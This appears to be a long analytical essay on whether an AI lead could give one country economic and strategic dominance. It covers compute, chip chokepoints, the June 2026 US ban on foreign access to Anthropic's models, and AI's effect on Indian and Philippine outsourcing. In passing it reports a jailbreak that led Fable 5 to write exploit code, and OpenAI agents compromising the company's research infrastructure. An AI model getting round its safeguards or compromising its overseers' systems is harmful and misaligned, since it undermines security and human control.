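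Sytsma ran thousands of simulations in which one bloc starts with an advantage lasting between 3 and 24 months. In some the gap closes, and in others it grows until the leader has over 100 times its rival's income. Both outcomes occur under a wide range of assumptions, but the share of simulations that produce each outcome doesn't tell us its probability, because nobody knows the true values of the most important inputs. For example, to set the upper limit on how fast a lead in AI quality could grow by itself, Sytsma assumes that the leader keeps a quarter of its extra speed in software research despite copying by its rival. If it kept none, the lead in AI quality could not grow by itself.

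The simulations are more useful for deciding when a lagging country should act. Intervening while the gap is small works much better than a stronger effort later. If the gap grows through wide use of AI and investment, the lagging country can often delay or prevent the leader's dominance, but little works once AI has begun rapidly improving itself.

### Doubts that growth would speed up

Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly. One reason is that when machines make something very cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on it, and total output comes to depend on whatever is still hard to produce. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of American farming, which became so productive that it now makes up less than 1 per cent of GDP, so doubling its productivity again would hardly affect the economy. Models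 in which machines can't do a few tasks lead to the same conclusion about growth.

Other economists disagree. Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, quoted in Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, expects AGI to end the industrial age just as industry ended the age before it. Dorrell also reports predictions of sustained growth of 20 to 30 per cent a year. But even 30 per cent growth would not by itself let one country outgrow the others, because if every country grew at that rate, their shares of world output would stay the same.

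Shares of world output may become hard to interpret. Phil Trammell points out in an Epoch AI interview that real GDP is not a simple quantity, because new goods keep changing what people value. If AI made software almost free, the country that produced most of it could become more powerful while its share of world output fell. Counts of chips, power stations and robots would probably be a better measure of which country was pulling ahead.

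### What OpenAI reports about its own research

The argument that a lead compounds is easiest to test at the companies that develop AI, since they use it to build its successors. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. Before June, the agents worked less than the staff did. Over half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI expects its overall progress to speed up by less than these figures suggest, because research also needs compute and people will increasingly spend their time on whatever is hardest to automate.

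In a second report in November, OpenAI said its agents had completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, twice the rate in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

If agents did 46 per cent of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go at most 1.85 times as fast (1/0.54 ≈ 1.85). The real gain is probably smaller because researchers choose which tasks to give to agents and compute is limited.

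OpenAI called its measurements preliminary in the September report. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, for example, but the company also had much more compute than in 2025. Many of its staff nevertheless have the impression that agents are meaningfully speeding up research. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a model.

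These reports are good evidence that AI has begun to do AI research, but weak evidence that a lead compounds. Rival companies can use similar tools, so all of them could speed up without the gaps between them widening. If AI let the leader work 1.5 times as fast as before and its rival 1.4 times as fast, the lead would grow each year only by the difference, about five weeks of progress at the old pace. A setback could cancel much of that gain. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and for two weeks it paused one type of training on the latest models it intended to release.

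### Autocracies and democracies

A country could also lose the competition in AI and still win the one in industry. Davidson and William MacAskill discuss this possibility in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* and ask whether authoritarian governments would have an advantage. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that these governments could gain one by making their countries save more and by ignoring environmental rules.

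A version of their example, in which automated factories build more factories, shows how much saving could matter. Suppose a factory can build another one in two years. If a country uses 75 per cent of its factories for this and the rest to make other goods, its number of factories grows by 75 per cent every two years. If its rival uses only 50 per cent, its number grows by 50 per cent. After 20 years, the first country has about 270 times as many factories as it started with, and the second about 58 times.

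The Soviet Union tried to grow in a similar way, by investing heavily in factories and machines at the expense of living standards. It grew fast for decades and then stagnated. In *The Soviet Economic Decline* (1995), William Easterly and Stanley Fischer attribute the stagnation partly to how poorly Soviet machines could replace workers, which meant that each extra machine added less output than the last. Capital and labour were gross complements, as in the earlier worked example with an elasticity of 0.5. Full automation would remove that obstacle, so the same policy might then succeed.

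Democracies would not necessarily save less. If most income went to a few rich owners of AI, they might reinvest nearly all of it, because people can only consume so much. But voters would probably want a share of that income to spend, and paying it to them would slow factory construction. A democracy in close competition with an autocracy would have to choose between its citizens' income and its future strength.

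AI might also remove two traditional weaknesses of autocracies just when high saving became more valuable. It might give rulers the reliable information they have lacked and, as Forethought suggests, end their dependence on human supporters. This is a serious reason for concern, though it depends on technology that no country has yet.

### When dominance would be an existential catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom says an actor has a "decisive strategic advantage" if its technology and other strengths would let it dominate the world completely. A country that produced 90 per cent of the world's output might still not have one. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't impose its will on either, because both have nuclear weapons. Economic size would become decisive only if it paid for technology that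 could reliably stop a nuclear attack, such as missile defences, and a rival that expected this might attack first.

Davidson and MacAskill suggest that a country with twice its rival's GDP could be the equivalent of 30 years ahead in technology, and so could dominate it militarily. The historical evidence for this is mixed. In 1840 China had more output than Britain but much worse weapons, because its output came mostly from a very large population of farmers. The estimate is more plausible if both countries are fully automated, because the one with the larger economy would also do more research.

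Dominance would also have to last. Britain's faded as other countries copied its technology. A leader in AI would eventually reach the limits of what technology can do, and other countries could then catch up. Davidson thinks a leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space while it was ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the rest would have an advantage nobody could copy. In November 2026 Forethought's *ForeWord* raised the possibility that SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in regular use. Rivals could still jam or hack American satellites or attack American launch sites.

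Even permanent dominance would not always be an existential catastrophe. If world output grew a thousandfold and the leader took 99 per cent of it, the other countries would still have ten times as much as the whole world produces today. If they could also govern themselves, their future might be unequal but good. Sytsma also distinguishes the capacity to dominate from the political intention to dominate. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers a more extreme outcome, in which the first project to build AGI becomes the world's government in all but name. Economic dominance would be an existential catastrophe if it let such a government take away most of what humanity could achieve and left nobody able to remove it. British rule over India was not an existential catastrophe in this sense, because Indians regained their independence in 1947, partly by withdrawing the cooperation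 of the officials, workers and soldiers it depended on.

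## The June 2026 ban on foreign access to Anthropic's models: which states hold power

Indians could weaken British rule by withdrawing their cooperation because Britain relied on their work. If foreign AI did most of a country's work, its people would have little leverage from refusing to work, and a foreign government could cut off the AI. The United States demonstrated this power in June 2026, when it barred foreigners from using two AI models made by the American company Anthropic.

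### The order and how it ended

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, which was better than any other at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against dangerous uses of this ability. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for a small group of trusted organisations to use in defending computer systems against attack.

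On Friday 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive barring every foreign national from both models, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. American export controls had until then mainly restricted chips and other hardware (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*).

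The directive cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get round its safeguards. The jailbroken model identified several software weaknesses and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

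Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and revealed nothing that attackers could not get elsewhere. In its tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same weaknesses. It also said that nobody yet knows how to make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop every leading company from releasing new models. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so through a transparent process set out in law.

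The comparison with Kimi is the strongest of these objections, because an American order can't stop foreigners from using a Chinese model. But officials may still have had reason to worry. Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, and a narrow jailbreak could be a step towards one.

*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers thought the government was punishing the company. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company would not let the Pentagon use them for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Others replied that Anthropic had invited the ban by describing an earlier version of Mythos as too dangerous for general release. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's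 advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A grudge against one company is therefore unlikely to explain the whole policy.

Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", but that its letter did not mention Fable 5. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 initially returned only to some American organisations, while Anthropic negotiated with the government about its foreign partners.

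By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. The company promised to give the government early access to its most advanced future models, staff to help test them, and computing power for the government's own research.

### How much a country could lose

The power a state gets from being able to cut off foreign access to an AI model depends on how much better that model is than the best substitute. Suppose a country's tax office employs 1,000 people and uses foreign AI that does the work of another 4,000. If the foreign government cuts off all of this AI, the office immediately loses 80 per cent of its labour. If the government cuts off only the best model, and the office can switch to one that does 90 per cent as much work, the office loses the equivalent of 400 workers, or 8 per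 cent. If the replacement does only half as much, the loss is 40 per cent.

In June the loss was small by this standard, because most customers could go back to older Claude models or use another company's, and they had used the new ones for only three days. Switching still takes work. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to trace every product that relied on the models directly or indirectly, and to check data rules and customer contracts before moving to a replacement. A hospital, for example, might not know which model its appointment software uses.

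The June order shows that the American government can cut other countries off from Anthropic's models. It does not show that the government can win concessions by threatening to do so, because it demanded nothing from those countries. The order was clumsy, since it deprived American users of the same models. But if an AI company learned to verify nationality, it could cut off only foreigners, and a second order would do less harm to the United States.

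The ban also applied to allies. Less than two weeks before the order, Anthropic had announced it was extending Mythos access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser whom Kahn quotes, found it absurd to ban Britons from American models while favouring sales of advanced chips to China.

A country can't store several months of AI work the way it can store several months' supply of oil. It can store a copy of an open-weight model, whose developer has published the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run it. But the country needs its own chips and electricity to run the copy, which will fall behind newer models.

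Having data centres on its own territory gives a country only limited power over AI. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, give the example of a data centre that Microsoft builds in Kenya. Kenya could tax and inspect it, but a foreign company would still operate it, and its AI would need frequent updates from abroad. The June order would have barred foreigners from using an Anthropic model even in a data centre outside the United States, because it restricted who could use the models, wherever they ran.

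### Compute, chips, money and electricity

Few countries could replace American AI with their own. The table combines figures from Phillips-Robins and colleagues with others from Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026):

| | United States | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of advanced AI computing clusters, 2025 | about 75% | 14% | European Union: under 5% |
| AI chip production, 2025 (United States = 100) | 100 | 1 to 4 | |
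| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $286 billion | $12.4 billion | |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 59 | 35 | South Korea: 8 |
| Electricity generated, 2023 (terawatt-hours) | 4,300 | 9,500 | India: 1,900 |

The figure for Chinese investment leaves out much state-directed money, so the true gap is smaller. Calling chip production "American" is also imprecise, because American companies such as Nvidia design the chips but factories in Taiwan make most of them.

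Estimates of the American lead in compute range from about 5:1 to 9:1. The shares in the table imply the lower ratio, but they date from May 2025 and count large clusters by location. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026) puts the ratio at roughly 7:1, and Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) puts it at 9:1.

Parrack thinks this lead matters more than being a few months ahead in research, because compute increasingly determines how many AI workers a country can run. If both countries needed the same amount of compute for each AI worker, a nine-to-one lead would give the United States nine times as many. If China needed only half as much compute for each worker, the United States would still have 4.5 times as many. China could therefore match the best American model and still be far behind in how much work its AI could do.

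Spending plans suggest that the gap will not close soon. Five American companies expect to spend over $700 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, much of it for AI. Brookings reports that Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese AI companies, plans to invest $53 billion over three years. Microsoft spent more than that in 2025 alone. Europe is even further behind. Its publicly reported major data centres together seem to contain less computing power than one cluster that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana.

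Electricity is the weakest part of the American position. China generated a third as much as the United States in 2000 but more than twice as much in 2023. A data centre needs both chips and electricity, so a country with chips for 100 data centres but electricity for 60 can run only 60.

How quickly a data centre can get electricity matters more than the price of that electricity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a medium-sized data centre worth about $10 billion over its lifetime. A one-year delay in opening reduces its value by $543 million, while doubling the price of electricity reduces it by $441 million. The United States is one of the two most attractive places to build among the ten countries they compare, but a one-year delay would drop it to fifth, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. Such a delay is quite possible because connecting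 a new source of power to the American grid took five years on average in 2023, and several states are considering laws to block new data centres.

China is short of advanced chips, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues think it has more than enough land and power for every chip it can plausibly make. Time points out that China's electricity could become a decisive advantage if it bought or made many more chips. The American lead therefore depends heavily on keeping advanced chips scarce in China, which the United States can't do alone.

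### Taiwan, the Netherlands and other chokepoints

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that only one or a few suppliers can carry out. The best known in AI are making lithography machines, which ASML does in the Netherlands, and manufacturing advanced chips, which TSMC does in Taiwan. Japan also makes advanced chip-making equipment, and South Korea makes much of the specialised memory that AI chips need. The Netherlands has about 18 million people and Taiwan about 23 million, so their importance to AI supports the claim that a state's strength will depend less on its population.

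Withholding these products would take effect much more slowly than the American order, which led Anthropic to switch off its models within hours. If Taiwan stopped selling chips, every existing data centre would keep running. Without new chips, a country whose compute normally doubles every year would have half as much as planned after one year and a quarter after two. If ASML stopped selling machines, chip factories could keep using the ones they had, so the effect on AI would take even longer to appear. By then, the country under pressure might have retaliated or found another supplier.

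The United States also has some control over the chokepoints. Its export rules cover some chip-making equipment that foreign companies produce with American technology, so the Dutch government can't decide alone where those machines go. Japan faces a similar limit. Its national project Noetra, backed by 44 companies and organisations, is developing AI models for robots and factories, but it plans to run them on about 27,500 Nvidia chips.

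Brookings advises middle powers, countries such as Japan, Germany and South Korea that are strong but can't match the United States or China, not to use their positions as threats. Threats would provoke the confrontation these countries want to avoid. But the Netherlands can benefit from ASML without threatening anyone, because American officials who considered cutting off the Dutch would have to think about how the Dutch might respond.

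The United States is trying to bring these suppliers into one group. Japan, South Korea and the European Union are among the 24 signatories of Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply chain for AI. In July 2026 China launched a rival body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 founding members. In August Reuters reported that the American State Department had drafted a letter warning that countries could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with it. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter. If sent, it could also discourage Japan and Europe from building something of their own.

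Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that a country could gain leverage by hosting data centres, much as members of the oil cartel OPEC do by pumping oil. They think even a single-digit percentage of the world's AI infrastructure could be enough, if the country could credibly threaten to take it offline. This seems optimistic for a country that hosts American-owned machines. The owners could move much of the work to data centres elsewhere, unless those were already full. They would also probably never build in that country again.

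### Chinese models and Chinese factories

Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) criticises a belief, common in Washington, that the United States could "lock in" its lead through chip design, cloud computing and the best models. The lead in models is the easiest of the three to question.

Fortune (2026) summarises Stanford University's AI Index, which uses scores from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one. In May 2023 the best American model led the best Chinese one by more than 300 points. By March 2026 the lead was 39 points, or 2.7 per cent, though the percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero. On a scale like Arena's, people prefer the leading model's answer about 85 per cent of the time when it leads by 300 points, and about 56 per cent of the time when it leads by 39.

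Arena probably understates the gap between the models, because most people's questions are easy enough for either one. The gap matters most for difficult work such as research or finding weaknesses in software. Freedom Frequency estimates that American companies are six to nine months ahead.

For many uses, a model that is several months old is good enough, particularly if it is cheap. Many Chinese developers publish the weights of their models and charge much less than American companies for access. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), this has helped Chinese models spread abroad faster and helped their developers improve them faster. An American ban on foreign access would probably speed up adoption further. A bank in Brazil that lost access to an American model for three weeks would have good reason to keep a Chinese one as a backup.

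China could also restrict access to its models by stopping its developers from publishing the weights of future ones, but it could not take back copies that other countries had already downloaded. For a country worried about a sudden ban, that is the main advantage of open weights over a service such as Claude.

Chinese companies and officials are also less focused than their American counterparts on having the best model. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this to both government policy and constraints on the industry. The government wants AI used throughout the economy, and developers who can't buy enough chips have a strong incentive to make efficient models.

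China's position is strongest in physical work. In 2024 it installed 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots, and it had about 2 million in operation, 4.5 times as many as Japan. In Davidson's model, one country can outgrow the others only if machines do physical work as well as research, so compute alone would not be enough. American AI might design a better robot, but China has more of the factories and suppliers needed to build it in large numbers. China's lead in industrial robots does not prove that it will lead in full automation, because most of these robots repeat a few fixed movements and could not do a job like plumbing.

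Forethought offers another reason to doubt that the United States would get most of the gains. To be productive, AI needs things like factories and customers, and most of them are outside the United States. Suppose AI enables a German carmaker to produce $100 million more a year. If competition between AI suppliers keeps the price at $20 million, $80 million stays in Germany. If only one company has a good enough model, it could charge nearly $100 million. Most of the benefit could therefore go to other countries, but only if they have access to the best models and a choice of suppliers.

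Forethought suggests that middle powers could secure access by hosting data centres in return for a guarantee, by investing in AI companies, and by becoming such large customers that the companies would lose heavily by cutting them off. Being large customers would probably not have helped in June, because the government decided to cut off access and Anthropic bore much of the cost.

### Four possible worlds

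*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026), an October follow-up to *The Compute Coalition*, argues that middle powers' best strategy depends on two things: how fast AI improves, and how large a gap in ability separates the leading models from cheaper substitutes, such as open-source ones. It calls this gap the "frontier premium". In the tax office example, the premium was the difference between losing 8 and losing 40 per cent of the work.

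The two variables give four scenarios. The researchers expect the United States to restrict access sharply in the first. The other gains and losses in the table are what the variables themselves imply:

| Scenario | Progress | Gap | Who gains | Who is most exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | The United States, its leading AI companies and countries it needs as suppliers | Countries with nothing to offer in return for access |
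| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | The leading country, and allies that it gives better access | Countries outside its alliances |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Countries that reorganise their firms and public services quickly | Countries with slow institutions, even rich ones |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Countries that use AI widely, whoever invented it | Countries that neglect skills and adoption |

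In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group builds systems that nobody else can easily copy. Large amounts of compute produce dramatic improvements, and developers stop rivals from training cheaper models on the best models' answers. American security agencies then limit who can use the strongest models, so only some countries have access to them. The researchers see the June order as the start of such a system. They also think a strong position in the supply chain is useful in nearly every scenario, and most useful in this one.

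Adopt for Advantage resembles Jeffrey Ding's account of how the United States overtook Britain, in which using a technology widely mattered more than inventing it. A government that expected this world would spend on training and on modernising hospitals and factories, while one that expected Chokepoint World might spend on chip-making equipment. Either could regret its choice, because these investments take years and the world could change in the meantime.

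The researchers acknowledge that the size of the gap also depends on the speed of progress. If cheap models always stayed eight months behind the best ones, faster progress would widen the gap in capability and give the United States more power over other countries. Present conditions seem closest to Transform or Die, since progress is fast and cheap models can do much of what the best ones can, but faster progress alone could lead to Chokepoint World.

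### Governments and AI companies

Counting the inputs by country may overstate the importance of governments. Google alone owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, several times as much as the European Union hosts. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks private laboratories increasingly rival states in power and reach. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* argues that the laboratories are indispensable to governments because they have most of the ability to build new models and most of the knowledge about what those models can do. *The table Carney wants a seat at?* (Newman, 2026) goes further and argues that private firms rather than states are writing the rules for AI. Mark Carney is the Canadian prime minister, who has called on middle powers to work together.

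The June episode is strong evidence that such companies are not more powerful than the American government. Anthropic obeyed the order the same evening, even though it thought the order was a mistake and investors valued the company at $965 billion, more than most countries' GDP. It still relied on federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Fortune (2026) notes that investors would worry about a government that could turn off the company's models at any time.

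The companies still have some power. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms earlier in the year, survived the loss of government business and challenged one of the Pentagon's decisions in court. In June the government also relied on Anthropic's engineers to fix the problem it had identified. But a company can resist in these ways only while courts hear its case and officials obey the rulings. Foreign customers had even less protection, since neither they nor their governments had any part in the decision to ban foreign access.

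Segal warns that politicising the government's relationship with the AI laboratories would slow innovation and reduce foreigners' trust in American technology. An order that stopped Anthropic's foreign staff from using models they had helped to build could do both. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry whom Kahn quotes, expected the order to persuade many Chinese-born researchers to leave American companies and return to China.

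Those researchers have the kind of leverage that coal miners once had, because the United States needs their work to stay ahead and they can take it elsewhere. OpenAI's figures suggest that much of AI development still requires people, so losing these researchers would set the United States back today. Their departure would matter less as AI takes over more of the research.

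## India, the Philippines and the Gulf: selling labour and selling energy

Whole countries also earn money from work that richer countries need. Indian companies write and maintain software for foreign firms, and Filipino call centres answer their customers. If AI did this work, both countries would lose income, and the fourth step of the argument implies that they would lose influence too. The Gulf states have few workers but plenty of energy, so they might gain from the same change by running data centres.

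### How poor countries have caught up

Trammell and Patel note that for about 75 years the poorest countries have, on average, grown faster than the richest. Economists call this catch-up growth. A poor country can import existing equipment and methods and make its underused workers more productive, whereas a country that already uses the best equipment and methods can grow only as fast as people invent better ones. In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) give the example of South Korea, which rejected advice to specialise in growing rice and, like its neighbours, exported cheap factory goods that needed a lot of labour before moving on to more complex products.

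Cheap labour also gives investors a reason to put their money in poor countries. Suppose that a rich country has 100 units of capital per worker, a poor one has 10, and output per worker is capital per worker to the power of 0.4. (This is the earlier production function with an elasticity of 1.) Output per worker is then 6.3 in the rich country and 2.5 in the poor one. But an extra unit of capital adds four times as much output in the poor country, because workers there have less equipment.

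If machines did all the work, output would be roughly proportional to capital. The rich country would produce ten times as much per person as the poor one, instead of 2.5 times, and an extra machine would add the same amount in either country. Trammell and Patel, building on Korinek and Stiglitz's work, conclude that countries' relative incomes per person would stay roughly proportional to the capital they started with.

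A poor country could still catch up by saving more. If its capital grew by 10 per cent a year and the rich country's by 7 per cent, it would close a tenfold gap in about 83 years. But people who spend most of their income on food can't save much. The conclusion also covers only relative incomes, so a country could fall further behind while its people became better off.

### How a country could become poorer

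Korinek and Stiglitz think some countries could lose in absolute terms too. Their argument depends on the terms of trade, meaning the price of a country's exports compared with the price of its imports. If machines make shirts cheaper, a country that sells shirts to pay for food can afford less food.

In their model, world output is K^α L^(1−α), where K is capital, L is labour and α is capital's share of income. Automation raises α. If α rises from 0.4 to 0.5 and the world has twice as much capital as labour, in the model's units, output rises by 7 per cent but total wages fall by 11 per cent. A country that had only labour to sell would become 11 per cent poorer. If the world has twenty times as much capital as labour, the same change raises wages by 12 per cent, because the extra output outweighs labour's smaller share.

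A government can tax the winners in its own country to compensate the losers there, but no international system exists to make the owners of an American AI company compensate call-centre workers in Manila. Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that governments would agree to create one.

Automation also makes capital more profitable, so people accumulate more of it, which can raise wages again. Korinek and Stiglitz find that workers end up better off if capital and labour are the only inputs and the long-run interest rate does not change. Workers can lose permanently if land or natural resources are scarce, or if machines replace labour completely. The theory therefore gives more reason to expect a painful transition than permanent losses, at least until full automation.

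### Software and call centres

India and the Philippines are a good place to look for these effects, because they export the kind of office work that AI does best. The table gives their industry associations' figures:

| | India | Philippines |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Year to March 2026 | 2025 |
| Revenue | $315 billion | $40 billion |
| Workers | 5.95 million | 1.9 million |
| Revenue per worker | $53,000 | $21,000 |
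| Growth in revenue | 6.1% | about 5% |
| Growth in employment | 2.3% | about 4% |

The Indian figures cover the whole technology industry, including hardware. The industry association Nasscom reports in *India's tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026) that $246 billion of the revenue came from exports. Gupta, Gandhi and Bahal (2026) report in *India Tech's Next Innings* that the industry produces nearly 7 per cent of India's GDP.

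Neither industry has collapsed. India's industry added 135,000 workers in the year to March 2026. Its revenue per worker rose by only 3.7 per cent, and inflation could explain much of that rise. There is little sign in these totals that AI is replacing people on a large scale.

*AI Reshapes India's IT Services Sector Contracts* (2026), a Reuters report published by Deccan Chronicle in August, described clients who were demanding steep price cuts and increasingly paying for results instead of hours. Some had taken work back in-house and given it to AI. Analysts at the bank BNP Paribas also found that clients wanted the savings from AI passed on to them, according to Prokerala's *IT Q2 results beat low expectations, but demand recovery pushed to FY28* (2026). Shares in the Indian companies the analysts follow had fallen by about 23 per cent during 2026, before recovering a little in the autumn.

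Suppose an Indian company charges a British bank $5 million a year for the work of 100 engineers, and AI lets 70 engineers do the same work. If the company keeps its price, the saving stays in India. If the bank negotiates a 30 per cent discount, Indian exports fall by $1.5 million a year, although the bank receives the same work. Korinek and Stiglitz describe this kind of loss, which can happen even as each remaining engineer becomes more productive.

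India's five largest technology services companies added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, compared with 3,097 a year earlier, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). One of them, Tata Consultancy Services, had laid off nearly 20,000 people the year before, which makes the 2026 figure look better by comparison. New graduates made up over 60 per cent of the increase. Among testing, maintenance and support staff with five to twelve years' experience, companies were laying off more people than they replaced. In the United States, by contrast, AI seems to have hurt beginners most. Beginners in India earn little, which may be why companies still hire them.

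In the Philippines, the industry association has cut its 2028 target from 2.5 million jobs to between 1.85 and 2.14 million, so employment could be lower that year than in 2025. The economist J.C. Punongbayan argues in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) that the cut partly corrects an unrealistic target. Reaching 2.5 million would have required growth of 9.6 per cent a year, whereas the new upper figure requires about 4 per cent, close to the recent rate.

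Employment figures may also hide some job losses. In *The Philippine Paradox*, Ammachchi (2026) explains that Philippine employers can put workers on "floating status" for up to six months, which suspends their work without ending their employment. Former employees accuse the American company TTEC of doing this to at least 1,500 people. They say the suspensions followed the loss of a client, so AI may not have been the cause.

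### How much of this AI has caused

The best causal evidence comes from American and European multinationals. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) studied 5,414 companies that already stored their code with GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, when it launched the AI coding assistant Copilot for businesses in January 2023. Each company had a date for reviewing its GitHub contract, set before Copilot existed, and companies with earlier dates were more likely to adopt Copilot early. Raymond and Dillon could therefore compare companies that differed mainly in their review dates. Simply comparing early adopters with companies that waited would be misleading, because the two groups differ in other ways.

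Among companies that adopted Copilot because of an early review, hiring of technical staff fell by 29 per cent after a year, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. Dismissals did not rise. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40 per cent, while hiring of experienced engineers did not change.

Raymond and Dillon found no shift in multinationals' hiring towards India, although cheap AI could have helped Indian programmers by making it easier to work remotely. If anything, hiring slowed more there than at headquarters, although that estimate is imprecise. The study covers the multinationals' own staff, not the outsourcing companies they pay, and it ends in June 2025, before businesses could buy some of the more capable coding agents.

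Other evidence is consistent with this but weaker. The World Bank (2025) found that in South Asia, job listings for the occupations AI could most easily replace had fallen by about 20 per cent relative to other occupations since ChatGPT's release. In such comparisons, a slump in the technology industry can look like an effect of AI, and Raymond and Dillon attribute at least half of the fall in technical hiring after 2022 to causes of this kind. Freelancers may have felt the effect sooner, because their clients have no long contracts to wait out. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a study of Bangladeshi freelancers, cites research showing that advertisements for easily automated writing and coding work on a large international platform fell by 21 per cent, relative to manual-intensive work, within eight months of ChatGPT's release.

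Besides AI, call centres in the Philippines face a threat from American politicians, who have proposed a Keep Call Centers in America bill. Punongbayan thinks clients may postpone expansion there before any such law takes effect.

Exports can grow without creating many jobs. Ohnsorge (2026), the World Bank's chief economist for South Asia, reports in *Jobs, AI, and Trade* that as the outsourcing sector rapidly adopted AI, exports surged and younger workers with fairly high skills lost jobs. India could therefore keep earning foreign currency from software for years after the industry stops offering most graduates a way into the middle class.

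### Selling compute instead

A country with cheap energy might replace exports of labour with exports of compute. In *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, Lokshin (2026) built a trade model of 85 countries for the World Bank to find out which could do this. The model compares countries by the combined cost of producing an hour of computing, delivering it abroad and persuading foreign customers to trust the supplier.

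Electricity prices have little effect on the cost of computing. Chips and other hardware make up about 90 per cent of the cost, and every country buys them at world prices, so production costs differ between countries by only 12 to 20 per cent. Suppose that an hour on a chip costs $2.00 in the United States and $1.76 in a country with very cheap power. If American customers demand a discount for the risk of using the foreign data centre, and that risk is equivalent to adding 15 per cent to the cost, the effective cost is $2.02, slightly more than in the United States.

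Expensive loans can have the same effect. Lokshin calculates that a company whose cost of finance is ten percentage points higher than a large Western cloud provider's pays about $0.29 more per hour of chip use. That is about four times the difference in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producers. In the example, the extra $0.29 would raise the foreign cost from $1.76 to $2.05.

Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest potential producer in the model, yet it has 5 megawatts of data-centre capacity and almost no foreign investment to build more. Malaysia, India and Brazil attract the most investment among developing countries, although their costs are only average. Reliable contracts, stable data rules and good relations with customers' governments seem to matter more than cheap power. The Carnegie researchers similarly found that a year's delay costs a data centre more than doubling its electricity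 price would.

Compute exports are still small. Lokshin puts the world's annual exports of cloud computing at over $9 billion, less than 4 per cent of what India's technology industry earns abroad.

#### The Gulf states

Unlike Kyrgyzstan, the Gulf states can finance data centres from their oil wealth instead of borrowing at high interest rates, and they have a close partner in the United States. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced plans for a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, a thousand times Kyrgyzstan's data-centre capacity. Saudi Arabia launched a state-owned AI company, Humain, the same month. Trammell and Patel observe that American firms build in the Gulf for its oil, not its workers.

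But selling compute is a harder way to earn income than selling oil. In the earlier example, a barrel that cost $10 to extract sold for $70. If hardware makes up 90 per cent of the cost of compute, and a foreign company owns the chips, the host country is paid mainly for electricity, land and buildings, which account for the other 10 per cent. The country could own the chips and earn the profit on them, but it would then bear the loss when better chips made them obsolete. It would still depend on Washington, which controls exports of advanced chips and, as the June 2026 directive showed, can cut off foreigners' access to American models.

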